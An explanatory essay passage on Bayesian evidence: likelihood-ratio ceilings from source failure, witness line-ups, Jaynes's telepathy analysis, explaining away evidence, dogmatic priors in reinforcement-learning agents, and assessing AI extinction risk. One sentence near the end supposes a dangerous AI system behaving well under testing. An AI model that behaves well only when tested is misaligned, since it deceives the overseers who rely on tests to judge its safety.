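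Marcello Herreshoff made a more general criticism in another comment. He argued that strong evidence more often makes an improbable claim worth attention than it makes a plausible claim nearly certain. Suppose that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of a random victim's licence. Inspecting a licence then can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of whom they are talking to. The likelihood ratio for a one-in-a-million name is still about a billion, because a thief who picks victims at random would rarely pick someone with that name.

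### The ceiling on the ratio

The limit is much lower when a failed source would produce exactly the report in question. Let *e* be the probability that the whole source has failed in this way, so that it would produce the same reports whether the claim is true or false. With probability 1 − *e* the source works, and it then produces these reports with probability *a* if the claim is true and *b* if it is false. The likelihood ratio of the reports is

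[*e* + (1 − *e*)*a*] / [*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*]

The ratio cannot exceed 1/*e*, because its numerator is a probability, which is at most 1, and its denominator is at least *e*. More reports from the same source make *b* smaller but do not change *e*.

If the prior odds are 10⁻⁹ and the source has a one in 10,000 chance of failing (*e* = 10⁻⁴), the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10⁴, so the posterior odds cannot exceed 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A thousand reports from this source leave the claim about as improbable as a dozen do.

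In practice the ratio is usually well below the ceiling. Suppose an instrument gives a positive reading 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so that each positive reading has a ratio of 4. If the instrument never jammed, fifteen positive readings in a row would have a ratio of about a billion, which is what the prior requires. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that it has jammed on "positive", the ratio is only about 350, because a jammed instrument always gives fifteen positives in a row, while a working one does so only 3.5% of the time even when the claim is true. Seven positive readings would have a higher ratio, about 1,860, because they are much more likely than fifteen if the claim is true and only slightly more likely if it is false.

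Independent sources raise the ceiling because their ratios multiply. Two sources that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ can supply a combined ratio of up to 10⁸, which takes prior odds of 10⁻⁹ to 1 to 10. A third such source raises the ceiling to 10¹², and the posterior odds can reach 1,000 to 1. But the *failures* have to be independent, not just the readings. If three laboratories buy the same chemical from the same supplier, and there is a one in a million chance that a bad batch would give all three the same false result, their combined ratio is at most a million and the posterior odds can't exceed 1 to 1,000.

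The attainable likelihood ratio therefore depends on how many separate ways there are to check a claim, and on what could corrupt all of them at once. For a person who would act at odds of 1 in 1,000, a prior of 10⁻⁹ is near-dogmatic if they can consult only one of these sources, but merely low if they can consult two that do not fail together.

### Witnesses who agree too well

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to police line-ups. The error rates come from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 52% of witnesses identified him, and when he was absent, 80% still picked somebody. If those mistaken picks are spread evenly over six people, an innocent suspect has a 13.3% chance of being picked.

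The model then adds a hidden failure. In 1% of cases the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or because the staff steer witnesses towards him. Each witness then picks him 90% of the time, guilty or not. If *n* independent witnesses all pick the suspect, the likelihood ratio for guilt is

(0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.52ⁿ) / (0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.133ⁿ)

The table compares this with a line-up that is certain to be fair. The last column starts from a 50% prior of guilt and allows for the bias.

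| Unanimous witnesses | Ratio, line-up certainly fair | Ratio, 1% chance of bias | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 2 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 91% |
| 3 | 59 | 15.2 | 94% |
| 4 | 231 | 11.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 814,000 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 13 | 48 million | 1.1 | 52% |

A court that starts at 50% needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to be 95% certain of guilt. The ratio peaks at 15.2 with the third witness, so no number of unanimous witnesses is enough. It falls after that because each further identification is mostly evidence of bias. Four witnesses at a fair line-up would hardly ever all pick the same innocent man, so if he is innocent and all four did pick him, the chance that the line-up was biased is about 95%.

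Making bias rarer helps less than one might expect. With one biased line-up in 10,000, the ratio peaks at about 376 with the fifth witness, and ten witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. The attainable ratio is far below the ceiling of 1/*e*, roughly 10,000 here, because five witnesses all recognise a guilty man only about 4% of the time.

A few dissenters can make the case stronger, because a biased line-up would seldom produce them. If seven of ten witnesses pick the suspect and three do not, the same figures, with a 1% chance of bias, give a ratio of about 215 and a 99.5% probability of guilt. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a Talmudic rule for the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. If all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. In the model, this rule greatly reduces the risk of convicting an innocent person, but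 real judges discuss cases, so their votes are not independent.

The decline also depends on a biased line-up being equally likely to produce an identification whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. If it still drew slightly more identifications for guilty suspects, the probability of guilt would dip and then climb again towards certainty as the weak evidence accumulated, but this would take far more witnesses than any crime has.

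Machines can achieve a much lower *e* than police forces can, but not zero. Encryption software often has to check that a large number is prime, and each round of the standard Rabin–Miller test lets a composite number through at most a quarter of the time. Sixty-four rounds should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. Gunn and colleagues estimate that over a month there is a chance of about 2.6 in 10¹³ that a memory error flips the one bit that makes the program accept every number. More rounds cannot bring the risk below that figure, which is over 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Error-correcting memory removes nearly all of this extra risk by reducing *e*.

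### Evidence at second hand

Most evidence reaches people as somebody's report. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, works out what a report is worth, in a paper that grew out of an argument about whether a television detective had proved his case. Let *p* be the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and *q* its probability if the claim is false. The third ingredient is λ, which he calls the lie factor. It is the probability that a witness reports the evidence when it did not occur, divided by the probability that they report it when it did. In compact form, his formula is

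ratio of the report = [*p* + λ(1 − *p*)] / [*q* + λ(1 − *q*)]

If λ is 0, the report is as strong as seeing the evidence, with a ratio of *p*/*q*, and if λ is 1, it provides no evidence. D'Agostini's example has two boxes, one with only white balls and the other with one white ball and twelve black ones. Drawing a white ball favours the all-white box by 13 to 1. If a colleague who tells the truth five times in six reports that the ball is white, then λ is 1/5 and the report favours that box by 3.8 to 1.

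The likelihood ratio of the report cannot exceed 1/λ, however small *q* is. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million for someone who saw it has a ratio of only about a thousand for someone who hears of it from a witness with a lie factor of 1 in 1,000. D'Agostini suggests that a person's lie factor can hardly be lower than about one in a million, and that in many practical cases 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 is already generous. The exact figure is a judgement, and he has no strong opinion about it. At his limit, one person's report can raise prior odds from 10⁻⁹ to at most 1 in 1,000.

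Xu's 20 million doesn't break this limit, even though it rests on one person's word, because λ concerns a *particular* false report and hardly anyone falsely claims to be Mark Xu. D'Agostini's figure suits courtroom evidence, where a mistake or a lie is likely to point at the defendant, but it should not be applied to everything a person says.

The formula also explains why ten weak pieces of evidence can be better than one strong one. If no report could be false, ten independent items with a ratio of 10 each would equal a single item with a ratio of 10¹⁰. If every report has a lie factor of 1 in 100, the single item's ratio falls to about 100. Each weak item's ratio falls only from 10 to about 9.2, provided the item is nearly certain when the claim is true, and the ten together still have a ratio of about 4 billion. This works only if the ten reports would have to be wrong independently.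 If one dishonest investigator could have planted all ten items, the chance of that would again limit the combined ratio.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

D'Agostini passes on a warning from I. J. Good, a statistician who knew Turing during the war. Good wrote that if the only hypothesis that seems to explain the facts started with very small odds, that is evidence that someone has overlooked an alternative. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the classic example in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook, where he asks how strongly a person should believe in extrasensory perception. He rejects zero as "too dogmatic" and gives his own figure as −100 decibels, or odds of about 1 in 10¹⁰, which he reached by imagining experimental results.

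*Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of that chapter, applies this prior to an experiment that the telepathy researchers Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Random guessing would give about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly made 9,410. Her success rate was only 25.4%, but her total was 25.8 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

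The likelihood ratio compares the hypothesis that she could really guess right 25.4% of the time with the hypothesis of pure chance. Each correct guess multiplies the odds by 0.254/0.2, or about 1.27, and each wrong guess multiplies them by 0.746/0.8, or about 0.93. After 9,410 correct guesses and 27,690 wrong ones, the product is about 10¹³⁶. Choosing the success rate after seeing the score favors telepathy, but spreading the prior evenly over every rate above chance would reduce the ratio by only a factor of a hundred or so. By this calculation, the evidence would overcome even a prior of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A researcher who considered only telepathy and chance would be practically certain of telepathy, and Jaynes expects such a person to get angry when others remain unconvinced.

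Jaynes was unconvinced because telepathy and chance are not the only possible explanations. The researchers might have made recording mistakes. Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror for fun without anyone noticing. Someone might have left out her bad days, or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", intentional or not, and supposes that a person could think of perhaps a hundred. Many of them would produce a score like hers about as easily as real telepathy would.

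Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ in telepathy and 1 in 1,000 in deception, and gives the rest to chance. The data practically eliminate chance but fit telepathy and deception equally well, so the ratio between those two stays at 1 to 10 million. The reader's credence in deception rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, and their credence in telepathy rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷. This thousandfold increase is the limit of 1/*e* set by a 1 in 1,000 chance of deception, and it still leaves the probability of telepathy negligible.

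At Mrs Stewart's rate of success, about 800 guesses are enough for a ratio of 1,000 against chance. The other 36,000 could at most double such a reader's credence in telepathy. As they made an honest run of luck less and less credible, the credence it lost went to deception.

### What would have convinced Jaynes

Jaynes states that no experiment *of this kind* could convince him of telepathy, because he considered every deception hypothesis more plausible and knew of nothing that ruled any of them out. Unlike the stubbornness Lewis objected to, his refusal doesn't depend on a prior of zero, and it would end if somebody ruled those hypotheses out. They are also claims about what happened in a particular room with particular records, so investigators can look for signs of deception, and they deserve more patience than an excuse invented after the evidence came in. Jaynes cites later books by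 Hansel and Kurtz as further evidence for deception.

To convince him, an experiment would have to reduce the total probability of deception below that of telepathy. If his prior for telepathy is 10⁻¹⁰, no single laboratory with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error or fraud could do this. Three such laboratories could, provided nothing could fool all of them at once. Together they could multiply the odds by up to 10¹², bringing them to 100 to 1 in favour of telepathy. At Mrs Stewart's rate, 2,000 guesses in each laboratory would be ample. The effort should go into keeping the laboratories' failures independent, with different staff, cards and record-keepers, and with sceptics in charge who would be glad to catch her cheating. If she might have a trick that worked in all three, the results could multiply the odds by no more than the reciprocal of the probability of such a trick.

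Jaynes also experienced this as the person being doubted. In the 1980s he and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a Bayesian method for finding frequencies in noisy signals, such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance. It improved the resolution by orders of magnitude over the usual method. Jaynes thought other researchers would have immediately believed a claim of 50%, but the true figure made them suspect charlatans. He and Bretthorst overcame this by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing. These tests could rule out the main rival explanation, that the inventors had picked flattering examples, which more results from their own laboratory could not have done.

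Disbelief can also be a mistake. When Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. In 1803 meteorites fell at L'Aigle in France, Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists studied the fragments, and educated opinion changed, including Laplace's. The earlier doubters had given villagers' reports too little weight, but evidence could still change their minds. Because several people could examine the stones for themselves, error or deception was a much less plausible explanation than it had been for a traveller's tale.

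### The same report, opposite conclusions

Lindley's two scientists came to agree because they accepted the same likelihood ratio, but people who disagree about a source's honesty will use different ones. The table shows two readers of the report on Mrs Stewart who both think deception would be as likely as telepathy to produce such a score.

| | Telepathy | Deception | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
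| Trusting reader, before | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |
| Trusting reader, after | 99% | 1% | almost 0 |
| Sceptical reader, before | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Sceptical reader, after | 10⁻⁷ | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Before reading the report, both favor chance over telepathy, and their credences in telepathy differ by one percentage point. Afterwards they differ by 99 points, although both have followed Bayes' rule. Credences also diverge in Nielsen and Stewart's coin example, but only for a claim specially constructed to combine the coin with something unrelated. Disagreement about who is honest is much more common, and it affects almost everything people read.

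*Converging and diverging views* (Stults, 2009) reproduces the passage in which Jaynes draws this lesson. Jaynes points out that a scientist learns only that a colleague claims an experiment gave a certain result, not that it did. If deception is more probable beforehand than the claim, he argues, hearing the claim has the opposite of its intended effect. A reader of Stults's blog objected that a claim should never make itself less credible. The reader argued that even a dishonest opponent is slightly more likely to assert something if it is true, since liars risk exposure.

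The objection is correct about the table, where telepathy gains at least a little with both readers. Jaynes's condition makes deception the leading explanation, but it is not enough to make the claim less probable than before. For that, the report must be more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. Another of Jaynes's examples, retold in XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone*, can meet this second condition. Mr N goes on television to say that a common drug is unsafe, and his viewers differ in how far they trust him. Suppose two viewers start out 50% sure that the drug is unsafe. One considers Mr N nine times as likely to say this about an unsafe drug as about a safe one, and moves to 90%. The other believes that a competitor pays him to attack its best rivals, which makes him twice as likely to say it about a safe drug as about an unsafe one, and drops to 33%.

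Jaynes used the difference in trust to explain why scientists reach agreement and political opponents often do not. He wrote that scientists rightly trust one another because a reported experiment turns out to have been wrong only about once in a decade. By contrast, he thought virtually all news reporting was designed to indoctrinate. Gelman (2017), in *Ed Jaynes outta control*, recommends the book but finds both opinions disturbing. He remarks that extreme scepticism is a form of credulity, since people who can't trust anything they read end up believing whatever sounds good to them.

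The formula for the ceiling supports Gelman's worry. Suppose someone thinks each news report on a subject has an even chance of being propaganda that would have appeared whatever the truth. No single report can then have a likelihood ratio above 2. If they also think one organisation controls all the reports, the limit for all of them together is 2. Starting from a credence of 1 in 100, which is not especially low, this person can never get above about 2% by reading the news.

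## Evidence that is explained away or never collected

The reader who can never get above 2% by reading the news is limited by how they judge the reports, and a higher prior would not change that. If they started at 50%, a combined likelihood ratio of at most 2 could take them no higher than 67%. If they were certain that the same reports would appear whatever the truth, the ratio would be 1 and they would stay at 50% however many they read. A belief can therefore be immovable with any prior, when people interpret whatever they see so that it makes no difference or act so that they never see anything informative.

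### An observation and its absence

Suppose a person does not yet know whether they will observe E. Their credence in a claim H is then

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The first line splits H into two cases, and the second rewrites each case with the textbook formula for conditional credence. The right-hand side of the second line is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is, so the prior equals the expected posterior. If observing E would raise the credence, failing to observe it must lower the credence, because an average cannot be below both numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. According to LessWrong's short reference entry of the same title, the rule is also known as the law of total expectation.

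Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a book of 1631. The court took an accused woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but it also took calm as proof, because witches were supposed to put on a bold front. Suppose a judge starts 50% sure of her guilt and moves to 60% however she behaves. The expected posterior is then 60%, which breaks the rule that it must equal the prior. Each step multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, so ten of them would take the judge from even odds to about 58 to 1, although nothing she did could have counted in her favour. Anyone who attended a single trial would have heard only half of this reasoning. Spee noticed the pattern because he saw many trials, and Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

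The two possible changes in credence need not be the same size. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a theory, and an experiment has a 95% chance of succeeding if the theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Success would raise their credence only to 94.5%, while failure would lower it to 47%. The small rise and the large drop balance on average because they expect the experiment to succeed about nine times in ten.

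The rule doesn't exclude every immovable belief. A judge who counts both fear and calm as signs of guilt violates it, but one who says that guilty and innocent women are equally likely to be afraid does not. The second judge stays at 50%, is consistent, and may even be right. To show that they are wrong, someone has to challenge the likelihoods, for example by finding out how innocent prisoners usually behave.

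### Blame for a failed prediction

Likelihoods are open to argument partly because a theory rarely predicts anything on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment tests a whole group of hypotheses. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this from physics to all beliefs about the world. A person can always save a favourite theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption, one of the other hypotheses the prediction needed. Philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

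Explaining away evidence is sometimes the right thing to do. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, recalls that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to require. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams blamed the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where another one would have to be. Observers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it does not exist. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit without a new planet.

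Gershman uses probability theory to divide the blame. Let *h* be the theory and *a* the auxiliary assumption, and suppose that a result *d* is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise. Following the philosopher Michael Strevens, he gives the new credence in the theory as

P(*h* given *d*) = P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a* given *h*)] / [1 − P(*a* given *h*) × P(*h*)]

The theory always loses some probability. It loses little if it started out probable and the auxiliary was doubtful, and a lot if the auxiliary was nearly certain. The formula assumes that every rival theory predicted the result. Dorling (1982) argues in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that this assumption matters more than the priors.

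Dorling's case is the Moon, which appeared to be speeding up slightly over the centuries. Laplace's calculation seemed to explain this with Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in it. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too weak to affect the Earth's rotation. Dorling guesses that a typical astronomer gave the theory a probability of 90% and the assumption 60%. Hardly any serious rival theory predicted the effect either, so he supposes that only 2% of the credence in rivals belonged to theories that did. The first three rows of the table are his calculations. The last two were calculated by the same method, but on the assumption that all the rivals predicted the result, as in Gershman's formula.

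| Theory, before | Auxiliary, before | Rivals that predicted the result | Theory, after | Auxiliary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 2% | 89.7% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 90% | 2% | 56% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% | 75% | 16.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% | 8% | 91% |

The astronomers could reasonably dismiss the result because abandoning Newton's theory would not have helped them explain it. In the second row, the result counts almost entirely against the auxiliary, even though the auxiliary began as more probable than the theory. Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Rival theories more or less predicted that they would rise, and Marx had to be almost certain of his auxiliary assumptions to predict a revolution at all. His position was close to the last row, where one failed prediction lowers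 a theory's probability from 90% to 8%.

Someone who blames an auxiliary hypothesis for a failed prediction should be able to say what the rival theories predicted. If the rivals predicted the result and the theory did not, a strong prior in the theory's favor gives it little protection.

It is less clear whether people divide blame this way. Gershman describes an experiment in which people chose between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. Some were told that a tycoon would occasionally replace the contents with gold, and others that a bandit would occasionally replace them with rocks, but nobody was told when this happened. Rocks were more informative when the tycoon was around, because he could not have put them there. People did learn more from bad outcomes with the tycoon than with the bandit, though they also had an overall optimistic bias. Gershman claims only that stubbornness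 does not by itself prove irrationality. A proper test would have to measure people's hypotheses, priors and likelihoods separately, which he said nobody had done systematically.

### What an excuse should cost

A person can explain away evidence against a theory without lowering the theory's probability only if they already expected the excuse to be true. *On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) analyses ad hoc assumptions, which people add to a theory to accommodate an awkward result. If the assumption was improbable given the theory, and the theory's negation can accommodate the result without a similar assumption, then adopting the ad hoc assumption lowers the probability of the theory. A person who adopts it and keeps their old credence is "not counting the cost".

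Each excuse for a failed prediction makes a theory less probable, and these reductions multiply. Suppose a theory starts at 90% and fails five predictions that its rival got right. Each time, a supporter finds an excuse that had a 20% chance of being true, given the theory and the earlier excuses. The probability that all five are true is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 in favor of the theory to about 350 to 1 against it. No single excuse looks outrageous, so a supporter who judges each one separately may never notice how improbable they are together. Gershman gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why the Jewish population of Europe fell by six million. If they say that the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why the immigration statistics don't match, and if they say that someone falsified the statistics, they have to explain why.

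One sweeping excuse can lower the odds of a theory less than five small ones. Suppose the supporter assumes instead that a single group falsifies all the evidence on the subject, and that this had a 1 in 100 chance of being true given the theory. The odds fall from 9:1 to 9:100, or about 8%, and then stop falling, because the assumption accounts for every later result too. The ceiling of 1/*e* applies again, with falsification as the rival explanation. An honest supporter would accept this single drop to 8%, but someone who ignores it stays at 90% and can dismiss everything that follows.

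The best remedy is to check the excuse separately from the theory. In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about whether certain atoms gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick tested Pettersson's assistants under conditions in which no particles could have reached the screen, and they reported just as many flashes. Neptune's existence could also be checked separately, because anyone with a good telescope could look for the planet, and astronomers found it.

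### An agent that never looks

A person can also interpret every observation correctly and still never learn, if their beliefs stop them from collecting the evidence they need. The clearest proof comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined an idealised agent called AIXI, which always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It calculates expected reward using a universal mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of every environment that a computer program could describe, with every weight positive.

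The usual weights favour simple environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent under such weights. But this is an average over the environments that are likely under its prior, and AIXI might do badly in the actual environment. No program could run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly it can do. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem takes any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε above zero. It states that there is another universal mixture ξ′ for which the following holds: if the agent has followed π so far, and ξ gives π an expected future reward above ε, then π's next action is the only best one according to ξ′. Leike and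 Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this fate "hell".
2. Let ξ′ give this punishing environment a weight of ½ and the original mixture ξ a weight of ε/2. The odds between them are 1 to ε. Every computable environment had a positive weight in ξ, so it still has one in ξ′.
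3. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at 1 to ε.
4. If the agent departs from π, it can receive a reward only if the punishing environment is not the true one. Its credence in that is ε/(1 + ε), and the reward is at most 1, so the expected reward of departing is less than ε.
5. Following π has an expected reward above ε, so the agent goes on following it.

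A machine with two levers illustrates this. The left lever pays 0.5 every time. The agent gives 1% credence to the true hypothesis, that the right lever pays 1 every time, and 99% to the hypothesis that pulling the right lever once stops the machine from ever paying again. Always pulling the left lever is worth 0.5 per turn, and always pulling the right one is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 per turn, so the agent pulls the left lever and receives 0.5. That payment was certain under both hypotheses, so the agent's credence in the true one stays at 1%, even after a million pulls.

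The credence does not have to be low. At 40%, the right lever is worth 0.4 per turn, and the agent still never pulls it. It would pull it only if its credence were above 50%, and nothing it sees from the left lever will ever raise its credence that far.

This agent obeys Cromwell's rule throughout. It gives the truth a positive credence and updates without error. Its prior isn't near-dogmatic either, because one payment from the right lever would prove the true hypothesis. The agent doesn't try that lever because it expects the test to be ruinous. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how slight the distortion of the prior can be. It gives a later version of the theorem in which every environment keeps at least a fraction ε of its original weight. If ε is about one in a thousand, ten bits of evidence would make up for the lost weight, but the agent never obtains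 them.

This result depends on the agent believing that the punishment is permanent. Suppose the agent instead assigns 99% probability to the right lever being a dud, which yields nothing when pulled but leaves the left lever working. Over 1,000 turns, pulling only the left lever yields 500. Trying the right lever once and then using the better one yields 1,000 if the right lever is good and 499.5 if it is a dud, which averages about 504.5, so the agent tries it. Leike and Hutter mention a general result that in one class of environments where the agent can always get back to where it was, a sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent learns to act optimally.

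In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of ones and zeros. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this trap, because no threat of hell can deter it. The stuck agent still becomes very good at predicting what will happen to it. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, much as opinions merge in the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, but it learns nothing about the actions it does not take. A good record of predictions therefore doesn't protect a person from this kind of error if all the predictions concern the path they were going to take anyway.

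One could object that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs is unnatural, but note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The theorem also doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What exploration costs

The standard remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current credence in it. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain, then picks again. At the machine with two levers, each pick has a 1% chance of selecting the true hypothesis, so the agent has a 63% chance of trying the right lever within 100 picks and a 99% chance within 500. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between such an agent's expected future reward and the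 best achievable shrinks towards zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves a stronger guarantee for agents that look only a limited distance ahead and are more likely to explore when they expect to learn more.

These guarantees don't keep the agent out of the trap. If the trap is real, Thompson sampling is certain to lead the agent into it unless the agent's credence in the trap reaches 100%, and pulling the left lever never raises that credence. Once trapped, the agent meets the standard trivially, because all rewards are zero and no action is better than any other. The 2016 proof also limits the total reward lost, but only in environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes.

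*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves this formally. An agent with the stronger guarantee must keep trying everything, unless it can reach a state where near-maximal rewards are assured forever. It will therefore eventually either cause each conceivable event or become unable to cause it. Its own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. For most agents, being unable to destroy themselves would mean having lost much of their power to act.

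*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a bad universal prior, under which AIXI does not converge to acting optimally. It says that good exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate such failures. Exploration can alleviate the failure to learn, but it cannot make an irreversible test safe.

People can usually inspect the machine, an option the two-lever example leaves out. Suppose an inspection has no downside and gives the right answer nine times in ten. Three independent reports that the right lever is safe would multiply the odds by 729 and raise the agent's credence from 1% to 88% without it pulling either lever. Leike and Hutter's construction rules this out because *any* departure from the policy, including an inspection, leads to hell. A person is in a similar position if they believe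 that merely listening to the other side would corrupt them. Someone who considers listening a waste of time also learns nothing, but they have far less to lose by trying it.

### Evidence that arrives with the catastrophe

The claim that some technology causes human extinction resembles a claim with a prior too low for evidence to move, because the only observation that would prove it is the extinction itself, after which nobody could update. Anyone who demands this proof before taking a precaution will never take it. The claim that the technology is safe is easier to confirm, but only by building it and surviving.

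Humanity's survival so far may not tell us much about extinction risk either. If the claim is that a machine will kill everyone once someone builds it, survival before then is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Survival would count against a claim of steady danger, since a 10% risk of extinction every year would leave humanity only a 12% chance of lasting twenty years. Some philosophers doubt even this, because nobody could have observed humanity's extinction.

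The remaining evidence is intermediate, such as near misses, smaller accidents, tests on weaker versions and knowledge of how the thing works. Its strength depends on a likelihood ratio, which is only useful if it can be estimated before the catastrophe happens. Suppose two engineers each give a new dam a 5% chance of collapsing when the reservoir first fills. When the reservoir is half full, water seeps through the wall. One engineer thinks that 80% of dams that will collapse and 20% of sound ones seep at this stage, and raises the estimate to 17%. The other thinks that 80% of new dams seep whether or not they later collapse, and stays at 5%. They can resolve the disagreement by looking up how often earlier dams seeped, both those that held and those that failed.

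There are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate a likelihood ratio. People have to argue for one by explaining why an observation would be more probable if the catastrophe were coming than if it were not. For instance, an AI system's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would probably behave well too. Comparisons with other technologies and species can inform these arguments, but people have to defend those comparisons too.

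Conservation of expected evidence still constrains such arguments. Suppose someone assigns a catastrophe a probability of 10%, and thinks a certain warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 3% chance if it is not. Seeing the sign should raise their probability to about 53%, and if the period in which it could appear passes without it, their probability should fall to about 7%. If they refuse to lower their probability at all, they cannot treat the sign as a warning if it appears.

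## What can justify a very low probability

Many credences of one in a million or lower are reasonable. A person who expects a particular lottery ticket to lose, or who won't invest in a perpetual motion machine, is not being dogmatic. People who put the risk from advanced AI near zero may think it belongs with these cases. They could defend such a low number with a long record in which nothing of the kind has happened, a well-tested physical law, many mutually exclusive alternatives, or a chain of steps that must all succeed.

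### A long record

If an event has had *n* independent chances to happen and never has, its rate is probably below about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of the event never happening. If 300 parachutes all open, for example, a failure rate of 1% is still plausible. It would take about three million openings without a failure to support a rate as low as one in a million.

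Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply similar reasoning to natural causes of extinction. If the annual risk is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting that long. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have had a 10% chance. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 would have given it the same 10% chance of lasting that long.

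A record of survival may be weak evidence of low risk, because nobody could have observed the opposite outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, note that people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if cosmic disasters typically sterilised a region every 10,000 years. They avoid this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to limit the rate to about one per billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model how long humans needed to become capable of studying their own past. In their simplest model, the selection effect less than doubles the upper bounds on extinction risk, because a species that survived a high risk by luck would usually have developed science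 early and would have a short record. The bounds fail only if species almost never develop science early, for instance if it always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

If a record misleads, the more likely reason is that conditions have changed. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes from their general limit, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no guarantee for risks that earlier humans did not face. A machine more capable than people would be such a risk. Humans have not faced one in 200,000 years, so their survival is not a test of that risk.

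### A well-tested law

A machine that produced more energy than it consumed would break the law of conservation of energy, which people have tested in an enormous variety of systems. A physicist can dismiss the machine without finding the fault in it, because the law applies however the machine works.

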